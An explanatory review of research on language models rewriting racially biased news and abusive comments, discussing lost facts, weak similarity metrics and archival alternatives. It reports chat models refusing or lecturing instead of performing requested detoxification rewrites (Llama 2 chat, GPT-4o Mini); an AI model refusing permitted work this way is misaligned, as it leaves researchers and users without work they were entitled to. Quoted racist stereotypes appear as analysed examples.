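Rewording may not solve the whole problem. A newspaper's choice of stories can be biased, and a model can't calm the language much if the events themselves are violent. Inoshita (2026), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control*, had GPT-4.1-mini tone down 800 news texts without losing facts. An automatic emotion score fell by about a fifth for sports and business news but not at all for world news, where words such as "explosion" and "attack"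 were facts, as "stabbed" would be in a crime report.

### Whether the meaning stayed

For each prompt, Kuo and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between originals and rewrites, and people's similarity ratings for such pairs.

| Prompt | Cosine similarity (−1 to 1) | Human rating (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.871 | 0.629 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.837 | 0.712 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.797 | 0.643 |

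Human raters preferred Prompt 2, but Prompt 1 had the highest cosine similarity, which Kuo and colleagues attribute to its requiring the fewest changes. The prompts' human ratings differ by less than 0.1 on a scale four points wide.

All three human averages are positive, but only about two thirds of the way up the scale. An average doesn't show how the ratings vary. If 71 of 100 ratings are 1 and the rest are 0, the average is 0.71 and every rewrite is a fair match for the original. If 68 are 2 and 32 are −2, the average is 0.72, but about a third of the rewrites badly distort the original.

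It is also unclear what similarity score a good rewrite should get. Removing "treat violence as a way of life" from a paragraph is meant to change its meaning, so a rater who lowers the score for that change is answering the question correctly. An untouched paragraph would get full marks for similarity while keeping all its bias.

The rating for Prompt 3 is the most puzzling. Applying its rules literally removed nine of the 14 facts in the Carver Street paragraph, yet people rated its rewrites as slightly more similar to the originals than those from Prompt 1. Perhaps GPT-4o Mini often didn't follow the rules about race and kept the facts, or perhaps it removed the facts and people rated the texts as similar because they described the same events in the same order. The average ratings can't show which happened, but counting the facts in even fifty pairs of texts probably would.

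Cosine similarity doesn't show whether a rewrite has kept the facts. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared short texts with two kinds of altered version, one that changed a single fact and one that changed the style but kept the facts. In one example, the changed fact turned a study of a magnesium surface into one of a beryllium surface. The versions with a wrong fact had an average similarity of 0.99 to the original, against 0.83 for the faithful rewrites, and scored higher in 99.6% of 8,327 cases.

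The faithful rewrites were much longer than the originals, which lowered their scores, but even the quarter that grew least scored below the altered copies on average. Adeola used a different embedding model from Kuo and colleagues, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, the altered copies scored higher than the faithful rewrites, which is a good reason not to assume from Prompt 1's higher score that it kept more facts than Prompt 3.

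*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) discusses a summary of a crime report that got the victim's race wrong. The report was about a white man who told another man that a bar was "not for blacks" and hit him with a bottle. The summary described a white man attacking another white man.

A stricter automatic check tests whether the original supports everything in the rewrite. Inoshita's system produced two versions of each news text, one that was only toned down and one with an extra sentence of background. Their cosine similarities were almost the same, 0.846 and 0.827. But the original fully supported 95.1% of the versions without added background and only 27.8% of those with it.

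This check catches additions but not losses. It would pass "A man hit a shopkeeper" as a rewrite of "A man hit a shopkeeper because she was Vietnamese", since the first follows from the second. Checking whether the original follows from the rewrite would catch the missing motive, but it would also fail every successful rewrite for leaving out the stereotype. Someone therefore has to separate the facts from the stereotypes first, then check each fact.

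Kuo and colleagues did not count facts in this way, and the model's own account of how it preserved them is no substitute.

Asking readers directly whether the facts had changed would have been a modest improvement. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini soften the wording of ten opinion headlines and the text beneath them, under a rule against adding, deleting or reordering facts. They then asked 87 conservative readers whether any factual claim had been added, removed or changed. The readers said yes in 24% of judgements. The headlines were partisan rather than racial, and a yes doesn't identify which claim the reader had in mind, but readers were judging facts rather than general resemblance.

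### Newer systems and models

Nobody appears to have repeated the crime news experiment with 2026 models, and later work on debiasing news shares some of that experiment's weaknesses. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that writes news articles, highlights biased sentences and offers neutral replacements. Its best method reduced bias by 91.5%, as measured by the system's own detector. That figure should be checked against human ratings, because people and GPT-4o Mini differed in their ratings of crime news.

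Ghosh and colleagues used word overlap to measure how much content was preserved, and their best method scored about 0.96 out of 1. But a text can score high on overlap and still lose meaning. In one of their examples, a sentence about sanctions and tariffs, the system changed "these contentious dynamics" to "these dynamics". Removing one word barely lowers the overlap, but the reader no longer learns from the phrase that there was a dispute.

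Newer models can also misjudge how people will react to a rewrite. Feroz and Kunst had six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, simulate conservative readers. The simulated readers responded to the softened headlines, but real conservative readers did not. The models were predicting trust rather than looking for racial bias, so this is only indirect evidence that a stronger model would still judge bias differently from people.

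A current model would probably recognise more stereotypes than GPT-4o Mini did and leave fewer of them in the text. It might also follow instructions more closely. If so, it should keep more of the facts under Prompt 1, but it could remove race, religion and motive more thoroughly under Prompt 3.

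## News editors' check of rewritten sentences for missing facts

Two news editors fact-checked rewritten sentences one by one a year before Kuo and colleagues published their crime news study. The editors were part of BiasBlocker, a 2023 project by journalists and technologists from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism (ARIJ). Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but nobody appears to have published a comparable check by editors of a 2025 or 2026 model's output.

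The team wanted to build a plugin that detects bias in English and Arabic text as a journalist works, according to JournalismAI's *2023 Fellowship*. The International Journalism Festival's *Using AI to help detect bias and discrimination* describes the working version they had after six months, which points out biased text. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that the team never meant it to replace sub-editors or "fix" copy. Early in the project, the team asked ChatGPT to rewrite sentences, mainly to find out how much it could already do.

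### The prompt, the sentences and the checklist

The team used a one-sentence prompt to instruct the model to turn a biased news sentence into an unbiased one "by removing any subjective language or discriminatory undertones without changing its semantic meaning". "Any subjective language" covers far more than racial bias, and the prompt includes an instruction to preserve meaning but does not mention facts.

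In *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*, Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues (2024) gave this prompt to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta. For comparison, they also used T5, a smaller and older model that they had retrained on Wikipedia editors' corrections of biased sentences. T5's results therefore reflect retraining rather than a debiasing prompt.

All four models rewrote the same 50 sentences, which Schlicht and colleagues picked at random from the biased part of BABE, a collection of 3,700 sentences from American news. BABE covers 12 controversial topics and 14 outlets between January 2017 and June 2020, according to *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022). Schlicht and colleagues did not choose the sentences for race or give results by topic, so their figures describe biased news in general.

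Even the bias in these sentences is open to dispute. Master's students trained to spot biased wording labelled the sentences in BABE. On the part of the collection that Schlicht and colleagues used, the students' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39. Alpha is a measure of agreement much like kappa, but it works for any number of raters. A value of 0.39 is well above chance but far from full agreement. Eight students rated each sentence, and at least five had to call it biased for it to get that label, so up to three may have seen no bias in a sentence that the prompt presents to the model as biased.

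The editors wrote their checklist after a trial with ChatGPT showed them what could go wrong. Its five questions cover whether the rewrite is unbiased, keeps the facts, keeps the meaning, is grammatical and respects the author's style. Each answer gets a grade from 1 to 3. For facts, 3 means all of them are still there, 2 means some are missing and 1 means all are missing.

Two editors from the team volunteered to grade the rewrites. Each took half of every model's output, made notes, marked doubtful cases and fact-checked the text before grading facts and meaning. The other editor then reviewed the grades, and the two discussed any disagreements until they agreed. They didn't know which outlet had published each sentence. Because the second editor saw the first one's grades, there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently.

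The three-point scale is also coarse. One rewrite of the invented sentence about the nurse kept six of its seven facts and another kept three, but both would get a 2.

### Bias removed and facts kept

The table gives the percentage of each model's rewrites that earned the top grade.

| Question | T5 | Llama 2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it unbiased? | 34 | 86 | 84 | 62 |
| Does it keep all the facts? | 78 | 16 | 38 | 24 |
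| Does it keep the meaning? | 82 | 26 | 32 | 26 |
| Is it grammatical? | 46 | 90 | 98 | 88 |
| Does it respect the author's style? | 78 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The chat models removed much more bias than T5 and lost many more facts. Not every loss was severe. GPT-4 lost some of the facts in 56% of its rewrites and got the lowest grade in 20%, compared with 40% for Llama 2.

T5 probably came closest to returning every sentence unchanged, which would keep all the facts and remove none of the bias. Chat models replace many harmless words, and each replacement may lose a fact. The style grades support this explanation. The editors gave the top grade only to rewrites that made just the necessary changes, and no chat model earned it in more than 10% of cases.

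Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, found the same pattern within a single newer model, which is stronger evidence because only the guidance differs. They collected 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as breaking the site's neutrality policy and asked models to fix them. Without the policy, DeepSeek-V4 fixed 32.7% of the problems and scored 4.70 out of 5 for preserving the facts. When the prompt included the rules that applied to each sentence, it fixed 68.2%, but its score for facts fell to 4.13. The contrast was larger for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. Adding the rules raised its share of problems fixed from 6.5% to 64.5% and lowered its score for facts from 4.94 to 3.70.

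Another language model gave these scores, though two people checked 40 of the cases. Some of the apparent loss may also be legitimate, since a judge can mistake a disputed claim that an editor wants removed for factual content.

However, removing more bias does not always mean losing more facts. When Sun and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4 20 passages from the policy instead of five, it fixed more problems (60.8% against 55.1%) and scored slightly higher for facts (4.44 against 4.36). Among the chat models that the news editors graded, ChatGPT removed about as much bias as Llama 2 but kept all the facts more than twice as often.

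GPT-4 removed less bias than ChatGPT and also kept every fact in fewer rewrites, 12 against 19. With only 50 sentences, that difference could easily be chance. T5 kept every fact in 39 rewrites, and its lead over ChatGPT is too large to be chance.

An editor needs rewrites that are both unbiased and complete. Schlicht and colleagues did not publish the share that meet both conditions, but their percentages set limits on it. If a% of the rewrites are unbiased and b% keep all the facts, the share that do both is at least a + b − 100 and at most the smaller of a and b. That range is 22% to 38% for ChatGPT, 12% to 34% for T5, 0% to 24% for GPT-4 and 2% to 16% for Llama 2. An editor would therefore have to repair at least 62% of the sentences from any of the chat models. T5 may have produced more usable sentences than GPT-4, even though it removed little bias.

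### Sentences about migration and race

The clearest examples involving race come from the team's early trial of ChatGPT, so they have no grades. Nguyen and colleagues presented the change from Breitbart's "illegal alien" to "a person" as the model recognising a loaded term, but under the checklist that the team's editors later used, it would be a lost fact. "An immigrant without legal status" would have removed the label without losing the claim. Many editors would cut the suspect's immigration status as irrelevant, but that cut would also be a loss under both the checklist and fact recall.

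ChatGPT made the opposite mistake with "Chinese coronavirus", leaving the phrase in some of its rewrites even though the writer clearly meant "Chinese" as an insult. "Chinese" is an ordinary adjective in "a Chinese vaccine", so a model can't identify the insult from the word alone. ChatGPT could easily have written "the coronavirus", which identifies the same virus without blaming a nationality.

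A third sentence, from the left-wing site AlterNet, described white men in MAGA hats who walked around South Philadelphia without masks and gave "contemptuous sneers" to the "suckers" who wore them. ChatGPT removed "suckers", kept "white men" and changed "contemptuous sneers" to "disdainful expressions", which is more formal but hardly less hostile. It also added that people wore masks "to protect ourselves", a reason the writer had not given. Nguyen and colleagues called the result a neutral statement, but it still describes a group of white men as contemptuous.

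So ChatGPT kept race in one sentence and dropped immigration status in another. Two sentences are far too few to show whether it treats groups differently. A test would need pairs of sentences that differ only in the group mentioned, and the BABE sentences aren't paired that way.

In its worst error on a sentence about migration, GPT-4 removed a fact along with a loaded word. Donald Trump had given states and local governments the right to refuse refugees. Two former officials said that most officials "blind-sided the administration by opting in". GPT-4 wrote that most officials had "chosen to accept refugees", which Schlicht and colleagues judged to have changed the facts and the context. "Blind-sided" makes the officials sound treacherous, but it also means that the administration did not expect their decision. GPT-4 could have kept that fact by writing "to the administration's surprise".

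Software that scores toxicity wouldn't have helped with this sentence, because a text can score low and still be missing a fact. Schlicht and colleagues used the sentence to show that a text can be biased without any insults, and Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments, detected no toxicity in GPT-4's version.

### Accusations that became vague

ChatGPT made a different kind of error with political sentences in the trial, one it could just as easily make with a sentence about race. AlterNet had reported that legislators were "being swarmed by right-wing activists" who used "deceit and hysteria" to stop the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of equality between the sexes in the US Constitution. ChatGPT wrote that activists "from various perspectives" were approaching legislators about the amendment, which left out that the activists were right-wing and opposed it.

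That version omits who the activists were and what they wanted. It also adds activists on other sides, whom the original sentence does not mention. The accusation of deceit needed evidence or a source, but a sub-editor could have cut it and written "Right-wing activists are lobbying legislators to stop the amendment." If a model removed the same kinds of facts from "White residents campaigned to keep Black families out of the suburb", it could produce "Residents with various views discussed housing in the suburb", which sounds fair but hides the discrimination.

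Reuters reported that "anti-vaxxers" were preparing to fight any new vaccine. ChatGPT replaced the term with "individuals who have concerns about vaccines and their safety". Nguyen and colleagues objected that the blunt label was accurate here because these people opposed vaccines in general. Someone with safety concerns might still accept a vaccine after reading the trial results.

The vaguest rewrite came from a Fox News sentence in which BABE's raters had marked no biased words. The writer warned that a wealth tax could end up "hurting middle-class families". In ChatGPT's version, the tax "may have potential consequences" for them, so readers can no longer tell whether the writer expected it to help or hurt these families. The claim was arguable, but a rewrite is supposed to keep the writer's argument and state it in neutral words.

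### Changes that no one needed

Nguyen and colleagues found that ChatGPT changed even sentences that were fine, because the prompt describes every sentence as biased. It changed "fierce" to "passionate", "decided" to "concluded" and "goes viral" to "video gaining widespread attention". None of these changes removes any bias, and "passionate" is arguably more flattering than "fierce".

The two editors saw similar over-editing in the graded sentences. Some models removed words merely because they were confrontational or impolite. In a sentence about what carrying a firearm gives a person, GPT-4 weakened "the ultimate power of force" to "a significant level of potential force", although the original was dramatic rather than biased against any group. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues also found that models made extra changes when correcting biased Wikipedia edits.

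Models can also add facts. Where a text mentioned "Wilkens", Llama 2 wrote "Judge Wilkens". The title was correct but did not appear in the input, so the model must have supplied it from its training data. In the same way, a model could attach the wrong title, or a race, to someone who shares a name with a better-known figure. The checklist includes a question about whether the model changed the facts, but its grades cover only missing facts, so an editor has no obvious grade for a correct addition.

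BABE's sentences date from 2017 to mid-2020, so the models' training data probably covered many of these news events. Schlicht and colleagues recommend testing on news from after a model's training period. A model would have less information from training to add about those events, and more of what it added would be guesses.

As one remedy, Nguyen and colleagues considered asking the model whether it detects any bias before asking it for a correction. Kuo and colleagues' crime news study included such a step. It would protect sentences that the model recognises as unbiased, but it would not prevent needless changes within a sentence that contains one biased word. A rule limiting the size of edits may help with those changes, though newer models do not reliably follow one. When Abdulhai and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to make only minimal edits to student essays, the meaning, as measured by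 embeddings, still shifted more than when the students revised the essays themselves.

### Models as judges of lost facts

If a model could identify the facts its own rewrite had lost, an editor would need to check only the sentences it flagged. Schlicht and colleagues tested this by giving the three chat models the original sentence, the rewrite and the checklist. The models had to return only grades.

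The models' grades matched the editors' little more often than chance would predict. On lost facts, kappa was −0.01 for Llama 2, 0.03 for ChatGPT and 0.00 for GPT-4. The highest kappa across the three models and five questions was 0.20, for Llama 2 on whether the meaning had survived. The models tended to give top grades for keeping facts where the editors had given low ones.

The models also gave top grades for grammar, but the low kappas matter less there because most of the rewrites really were grammatical. A judge that gave a 3 to all 200 rewrites would have a kappa of 0, yet it would match the editors about 81% of the time on grammar. It would match them only 39% of the time on facts, so the models' habit of giving top grades made them useless for finding lost facts.

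Banning explanations may have made the models worse judges. Comparing two sentences fact by fact takes several steps, and the models had to give five grades without writing any of those steps down.

Later judges have done better on related tasks. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), GPT-5.5 splits a news summary into single statements and labels each one as supported, contradicted or left unresolved by the source article. Its labels matched human labels for 94% of 880 statements. Two people who independently labelled some of the same statements agreed on 87% of them.

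Splitting the text probably helps because the model has to judge each claim separately and can't leniently approve the whole rewrite. But like Inoshita's check on toned-down news, this check detects what a rewrite adds, not what it loses, so the 94% doesn't show how well the model would find missing facts, particularly when the rewrite keeps a vaguer version of them.

### Tests on newer models

The nearest successor to the editors' study, *UnBias-Plus* (2026), uses more sentences from BABE but no editors. Radwan, ElKady and colleagues retrained two small Qwen models to highlight biased phrases, explain them and suggest replacements, then tested the models on 175 biased and 175 unbiased sentences. Including unbiased sentences is an improvement for measuring over-editing, since the best rewrite of an unbiased sentence leaves it unchanged.

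The larger model removed 60.6% of the bias and the smaller one 57.5%. Both scored a little over 4 out of 5 for staying close to the original meaning. The smaller model found more of the biased words, 85% against 71%, but it did worse at avoiding needless edits to unbiased sentences, scoring 3.97 out of 5 against the larger model's 4.44.

GPT-4o Mini gave these scores. In the crime news study, it found much less remaining bias in rewrites than people did, so editors might score more harshly here too.

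In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026), a language model was told to rewrite whole political news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing any facts. A human expert compared ten rewrites of each kind with the originals to check for changed facts. None of the neutral rewrites had changed a fact, but three of the negative ones had, mostly because the model had altered quotations to make them sound worse.

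This result looks far better than that of the chat models, for which the two news editors found 16% to 38% of rewrites complete. Part of the difference may come from the explicit instruction to leave facts alone, which BiasBlocker's prompt lacked. The articles also weren't necessarily biased, so the model may have had less to remove. And the sample of ten articles is very small. Even if a quarter of all neutral rewrites changed a fact, about one in 18 samples of that size would contain no changed facts.

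Better models will not make the expert's task straightforward, because experts disagree about facts more than one might expect. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists graded AI answers to questions about the news. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral but only 0.39 on whether a claim in it was true. Most of the disagreement was about how strict to be, for instance whether the evidence was strong enough to say that "most states" held a certain view.

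Editors who compare a rewrite with its original don't have to establish whether a claim is true, which should make it easier for them to agree. But they may still disagree about how closely the rewrite must match the original. If "shouted an anti-Asian slur" becomes "made offensive remarks", one editor may record a lost fact and another a fair paraphrase. An instruction to check that "the facts are still there" is too vague to settle which is right.

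## Racist statements that have no neutral equivalent

A model told to remove the bias from "Roma are born thieves" and keep the meaning can't do both, because the sentence expresses only a stereotype. Without the stereotype, only the name of the group is left. A news sentence usually reports something besides the writer's prejudice, so a good rewrite is at least possible.

A language model can still produce a fluent sentence when a racist statement has no neutral equivalent. If the statement is that Roma people are born thieves, "Roma people have an innate tendency to take what belongs to others" sounds civil but makes the same accusation. "Some people steal" is true but is a different claim, and "People of any background can be honest" contradicts the original.

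When a model deletes a racist statement that has no neutral equivalent, the harm depends on why the user wants a rewrite. A forum moderator loses little, but a historian or a lawyer who needs to show what someone said loses the evidence.

### How DetoxLLM makes abusive comments civil

Researchers call rewriting abusive text in civil language "detoxification". In *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) call a comment "non-detoxifiable" if no civil version can keep its meaning. Their system, DetoxLLM, is a small Llama 2 model retrained on pairs of abusive and civil comments, with ChatGPT writing one half of each pair. It explains why a comment is toxic, then rewrites it. Because the model was retrained, its results are only indirect evidence about debiasing prompts.

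The method works well when the insult can be separated from the claim. One commenter, apparently writing about Britain's membership of the EU, complained of having "no say" over "any piece of scum" with an EU passport. DetoxLLM changed the insult to "the individuals coming into our country". This keeps the complaint about border control, so a reader can still argue with it.

A comment about slavery was much harder to neutralise. The writer insulted a woman, said that she was no slave and knew nothing about slavery, and then compared the histories of other races. Khondaker and colleagues printed four systems' versions of the comment.

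ParaDetox, an older model trained on human rewrites, cut the swearing but kept the argument that "All races have been treated bad or enslaved at some point in history". That sentence contains no offensive words, but its point seems to be that slavery gives Black Americans no particular grievance, and removing the swearing doesn't weaken that point.

BART, a smaller model that Khondaker and colleagues also retrained, produced a version saying that all races "have been involved in slavery". That wording no longer distinguishes enslaved people from the people who owned them. In BART's version, the writer also claims Cherokee ancestry and adds that the Cherokee "were never treated badly". The last claim is false, since the US government forced most of the Cherokee from their homelands in the 1830s, and thousands died.

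In DetoxLLM's version, the writer has Cherokee ancestry but doesn't "really think about how they were treated". That describes the writer's attitude, while BART's version is a claim about history, so at least one model changed what the writer meant. Civil wording may even make BART's false claim more believable by removing insults that might have made readers wary.

The fourth system, the standard chat version of Llama 2, lectured the writer about offensive language instead of rewriting the comment, and recommended "a more constructive and respectful dialogue".

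DetoxLLM can also lose plain facts. Another commenter admitted that a site had suspended their account for telling a politician to kill herself. DetoxLLM wrote that the commenter had "expressed some strong opinions towards a politician", which makes the suspension look unfair. ParaDetox kept the admission, although it changed "politician" to "someone".

Khondaker and colleagues accepted some of this loss. They preferred the version of their model that changed more of the text because they thought civil output mattered more than avoiding a few alterations.

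### A warning when the meaning changes

DetoxLLM has a safeguard that the debiasing prompts for crime news lack. A second small model compares the rewrite with the original and warns the user if the two seem to differ in meaning. In one training example, a commenter tells someone to catch a nasty disease and die, while in the civil version the commenter hopes that the person recovers and finds peace. ChatGPT labelled this pair as different in meaning, so the second model can learn to flag such reversals.

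Khondaker and colleagues tested the detector on comments that people had rewritten civilly and on comments that people had judged impossible to make civil. The detector was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the best detector trained on ordinary paraphrases. A detector that always answered "same meaning" would apparently have scored about 50%. The detector's warning is therefore useful, but the detector is wrong about one time in six.

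In one training pair, a commenter is surprised that a woman called a man the n-word, and the civil version says only that she used "a derogatory term towards him". ChatGPT labelled the two as having the same meaning. A detector trained on such labels may fail to flag a rewrite that hides the fact that abuse was racial.

People also rated the rewrites of 200 comments. For comments they thought could have a civil version, 67.5% of DetoxLLM's rewrites were civil and kept the meaning, compared with 40.6% of ParaDetox's. For the rest, a rewrite could get a good rating even if it changed the meaning, as long as it was fluent, civil and related to the original. Good ratings for those comments therefore don't show that the rewrites kept any of the original meaning.

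### Refusals and vague replacements

A model can get a high automatic score without doing the task. A program that checked for toxicity passed 97.9% of the Llama 2 chat model's answers, slightly more than DetoxLLM's 95.9%. But many of the chat model's answers were refusals or lectures, which contain no abuse and so count as successes. The chat model scored 11 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference versions, compared with 59 for DetoxLLM.

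Later models still refused some requests. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o Mini to rewrite toxic comments, partly because it refused less often than GPT-4o. It refused to rewrite some comments even after a second attempt with a more detailed prompt.

A refusal may be the most accurate response to a request to neutralise "Roma are born thieves", provided the model gives the right reason. It would be useful to reply, "This sentence makes only a racist claim, so I can't neutralise it without changing what it says", but not to lecture the user on respectful language, particularly if the user is a researcher or a victim who is quoting the sentence.

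Prompts can encourage the opposite mistake. A prompt in *Text Detoxification* (2025) requires the model to preserve the original meaning, but one of its worked examples doesn't. The original comment accuses the Catholic Church of being more welcoming to unrepentant rapists than to married gay people. The example rewrites this as "The church is full of unrighteous people".

The original makes a harsh accusation about how an institution treats two groups, and someone could support or dispute it with evidence. The replacement is vaguer and insults the church's members in general. A model that copied this example could introduce a stereotype while trying to remove abuse.

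Insults aimed at one person are often easier to rewrite than slurs for a whole ethnic group. *AraDetox* (2026), a dataset of Arabic comments and their civil versions, includes the retort "No, you are the dog, you pig". The civil version says that the other person is the one behaving unacceptably. This works because the insult also criticises how someone behaved. A slur for an ethnic group may express only contempt, leaving no criticism to keep.

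Even when a text contains a criticism to keep, the rewrite may change its tone too much. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) reports that the strongest models' rewrites tended to be overly polite. In one example, a customer's angry complaint about a slow delivery becomes so polite that the service agent misunderstands it. An angry account of racist treatment by a shop could lose its force in the same way, although the anger expresses no bias against anyone.

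Recent tests of detoxification measure several kinds of change but don't appear to count lost identity terms. *AraDetox* covers wording, similarity of meaning, sentiment and dialect, along with human judgements. None of these would necessarily show how often a comment about Black people became a comment about "people". Counting these changes would be fairly easy and would help distinguish rewrites that neutralise a claim about a group from those that only remove the mention of the group.

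### MBIAS and the meaning of "retained knowledge"

Raza, Raval and Chatrath (2024), in *MBIAS*, tried to train a model that removes bias from a text without losing its context. They took about 8,500 biased texts from news and social media and had GPT-4 write a harmless version of each. Twelve volunteers, three experts and nine students, reviewed and corrected these versions. The team then retrained a small Mistral model on the pairs to produce MBIAS.

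GPT-4 also judged the results. Knowledge retention was the percentage of rewrites in which it found no information missing from the original. Faithfulness was the percentage of claims in the rewrites that agreed with the original.

The judge found bias in 32.2% of the original texts and 9.5% of MBIAS's rewrites. The rewrites scored 88.5% for knowledge retention and 82.5% for faithfulness. The same Mistral model without retraining, given only a prompt with two worked examples, left bias in just 6.6% of its rewrites, but scored lower for knowledge retention (82.3%) and faithfulness (79.6%). Taken at face value, these results show that retraining preserved more information but left slightly more bias.

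The examples are good reason to doubt the scores. In the prompt for creating the training data, the first biased sentence is "Men are naturally better leaders than women". The recommended answer is a rebuttal that begins "Leadership skills are not determined by gender". The rebuttal may be right, but a reader who saw only the rewrite would think that the original writer believed in equality.

In another pair, "Migrants tend to send most of their earnings back home" becomes "Migrants contribute to economic diversity". Figures on earnings and remittances could confirm or refute the first sentence, but the second is too vague to check and is about something else. Raza and colleagues nevertheless presented the pair as an example of preserving the original intent. An editor who doubted the claim could cut it, ask for a source or attribute it to the person who made it.

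Human raters' scores were as generous as those from the measures. Three raters scored 200 of MBIAS's rewrites from 1 to 5, including one of "Women just aren't good at science". MBIAS wrote that women may face challenges in science but have made significant contributions. The average score for retained content was 4.9, although the rewrite disputes the original. The raters probably took "content" to mean the topic, which stays the same when a model reverses the claim.

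The model also turned an insult into a literal statement. A commenter wrote that the US had "a seven-year-old as its President", and MBIAS changed this to "a young leader". The commenter meant that the president was childish, not that he was young. This rewrite still scored 4.3 for retained content.

Raza and colleagues reported separate results for 13 demographic groups. The texts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minorities. These statements often express hatred without using slurs. The table gives the percentages for the racial, ethnic and religious groups.

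| Group | Bias before | Bias after | Knowledge retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90.5 | 13.6 | 90.9 |
| Latino | 84.8 | 15.2 | 90.2 |
| Muslim | 94.5 | 12.1 | 89.0 |
| Asian | 99.2 | 14.7 | 88.2 |
| Native American | 98.3 | 17.0 | 88.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 91.5 | 21.6 | 87.5 |
| Jewish | 82.0 | 10.3 | 86.2 |
| Mexican | 87.5 | 21.9 | 83.6 |
| Chinese | 86.5 | 28.3 | 79.2 |

MBIAS left about twice as much bias in texts about Chinese people as in texts about Black people, and retained less of the content. But the test set had only 430 texts across all 13 groups, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

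It is also unclear what the last column measures. Many hostile statements of this kind contain no fact to retain, only a false generalisation about a group. If MBIAS removed the generalisation, GPT-4 should have recorded a loss of information. If MBIAS kept it in polite words, the bias score should have stayed high. Instead, the output scored low on bias and 91% on retention, which suggests that GPT-4, like the human raters, often counted staying on the topic as retaining information.

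### Keeping an offensive term and explaining it

Archives and museums have dealt with racist language for much longer than language models have, and many can keep and explain it instead of deleting or rewriting it. *Words Matter*, a guide by heritage professionals, considers whether a museum should avoid a contentious term, replace it with a better one, or keep it with a mark and an explanation. *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used* (Nesterov, Hollink and van Ossenbruggen, 2023) describes this choice and studies how often large databases mark such terms.

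Suppose a photographer in the 1890s captioned a picture "Hottentot woman at the market". "Hottentot" is a colonial name for the Khoekhoe people of southern Africa, and many people now find it offensive. A museum could avoid the term by describing the picture as "Woman at a market", but then visitors looking for pictures of Khoekhoe people wouldn't find this one.

The model could instead write "Khoekhoe woman at the market". That is respectful and specific, but the evidence may not support it. Colonial photographers could use such labels loosely, and the original caption shows only what this photographer thought the woman was. Replacing the original word also hides how he described her.

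The third option is to print the original caption in quotation marks with its date and a note on the word's history. Readers can then still learn the woman's likely identity, the photographer's prejudice and the source of the label. Unlike a rewrite, this also works for a statement with no neutral equivalent. For example, "In 1895, the mayor wrote that Roma were born thieves, a common racist stereotype" is a neutral sentence that attributes a racist claim to the mayor instead of trying to improve it.

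Marking the offensive word leaves it on the page, where it can hurt the people it refers to, and adding a note makes the description longer. Marking also doesn't help an author who wants to make the racist claim in their own voice, because that claim has no neutral wording.

Few databases consistently mark offensive or outdated terms as such. Nesterov and colleagues searched for 75 English and 82 Dutch terms from the *Words Matter* guide in four widely used datasets, including Wikidata, which supplies many of Wikipedia's facts, and a Getty thesaurus for art and architecture. Offensive and outdated terms were frequent, even in the preferred labels that websites usually display. They were rarely marked, and contributors marked them in different ways.

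### What archivists said about removing bias

People who write catalogue descriptions have practical reasons for keeping old terms. Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, held a two-hour workshop with ten heritage professionals at the University of Edinburgh about software that flags gender bias in the university's archival catalogue. The participants never proposed removing bias or making the language neutral. At first they worried that the software was marking words for deletion.

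One participant explained that older records often identify a woman only by a title and her husband's surname, as in "Mrs. MacDonald". An editor might remove "Mrs." as sexist, but it may be the only clue to who she was. Another participant had used such a title to identify a woman in a painting, and then learned that her money had helped the couple build a large art collection.

A dispute about an ethnic label was harder to resolve. A person in the records had called themselves a "Highland traveler", a term now considered derogatory. A present-day member of the community asked the archive to use "Gypsy Roma Traveler" instead. The archivist had to weigh the person's own words against the wishes of people who live with the label today. If a model had simply substituted the modern term, no one would have noticed that there was a choice to make.

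The group agreed that it was best to include as many of the terms as possible, with context, although some feared the result would be clumsy to read. They also wanted dates on descriptions, so that readers could tell whether a biased phrase came from the original collector or a recent archivist. Havens and colleagues concluded that removing bias from heritage records can erase evidence of historical injustice.

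Ten people from one university can't speak for the profession, and the workshop concerned gender more than race. Still, the argument about evidence applies at least as strongly to colonial records. It applies less to new writing, because a journalist with a stereotype in a draft doesn't share an archivist's duty to preserve what a collector wrote in 1895.

### Software that marks terms automatically

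Archives don't have time to explain terms by hand, and a simple word search returns far too many irrelevant results. Nesterov and colleagues' search for "colored" returned more than 10,000 pieces of text, many of which described coloured objects. "Primitive" is contentious in "primitive society" but not in "primitive data type". Nesterov and colleagues therefore compared the words around each term with background information about its offensive sense, and kept the closer matches.

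*Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (2025) describes a tool that explains contentious terms in heritage records without changing the records. It looks for terms from a multilingual vocabulary, which its developers created with marginalised communities and heritage professionals, and uses language models to help decide whether a term is contentious in its context. It then adds an explanation of the term's history and of how people see it now. The tool has processed more than 7.9 million records.

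A list of biased terms can't identify a stereotype written in ordinary words. "Women just aren't good at science" and "Roma are born thieves" contain no term that belongs on such a list.

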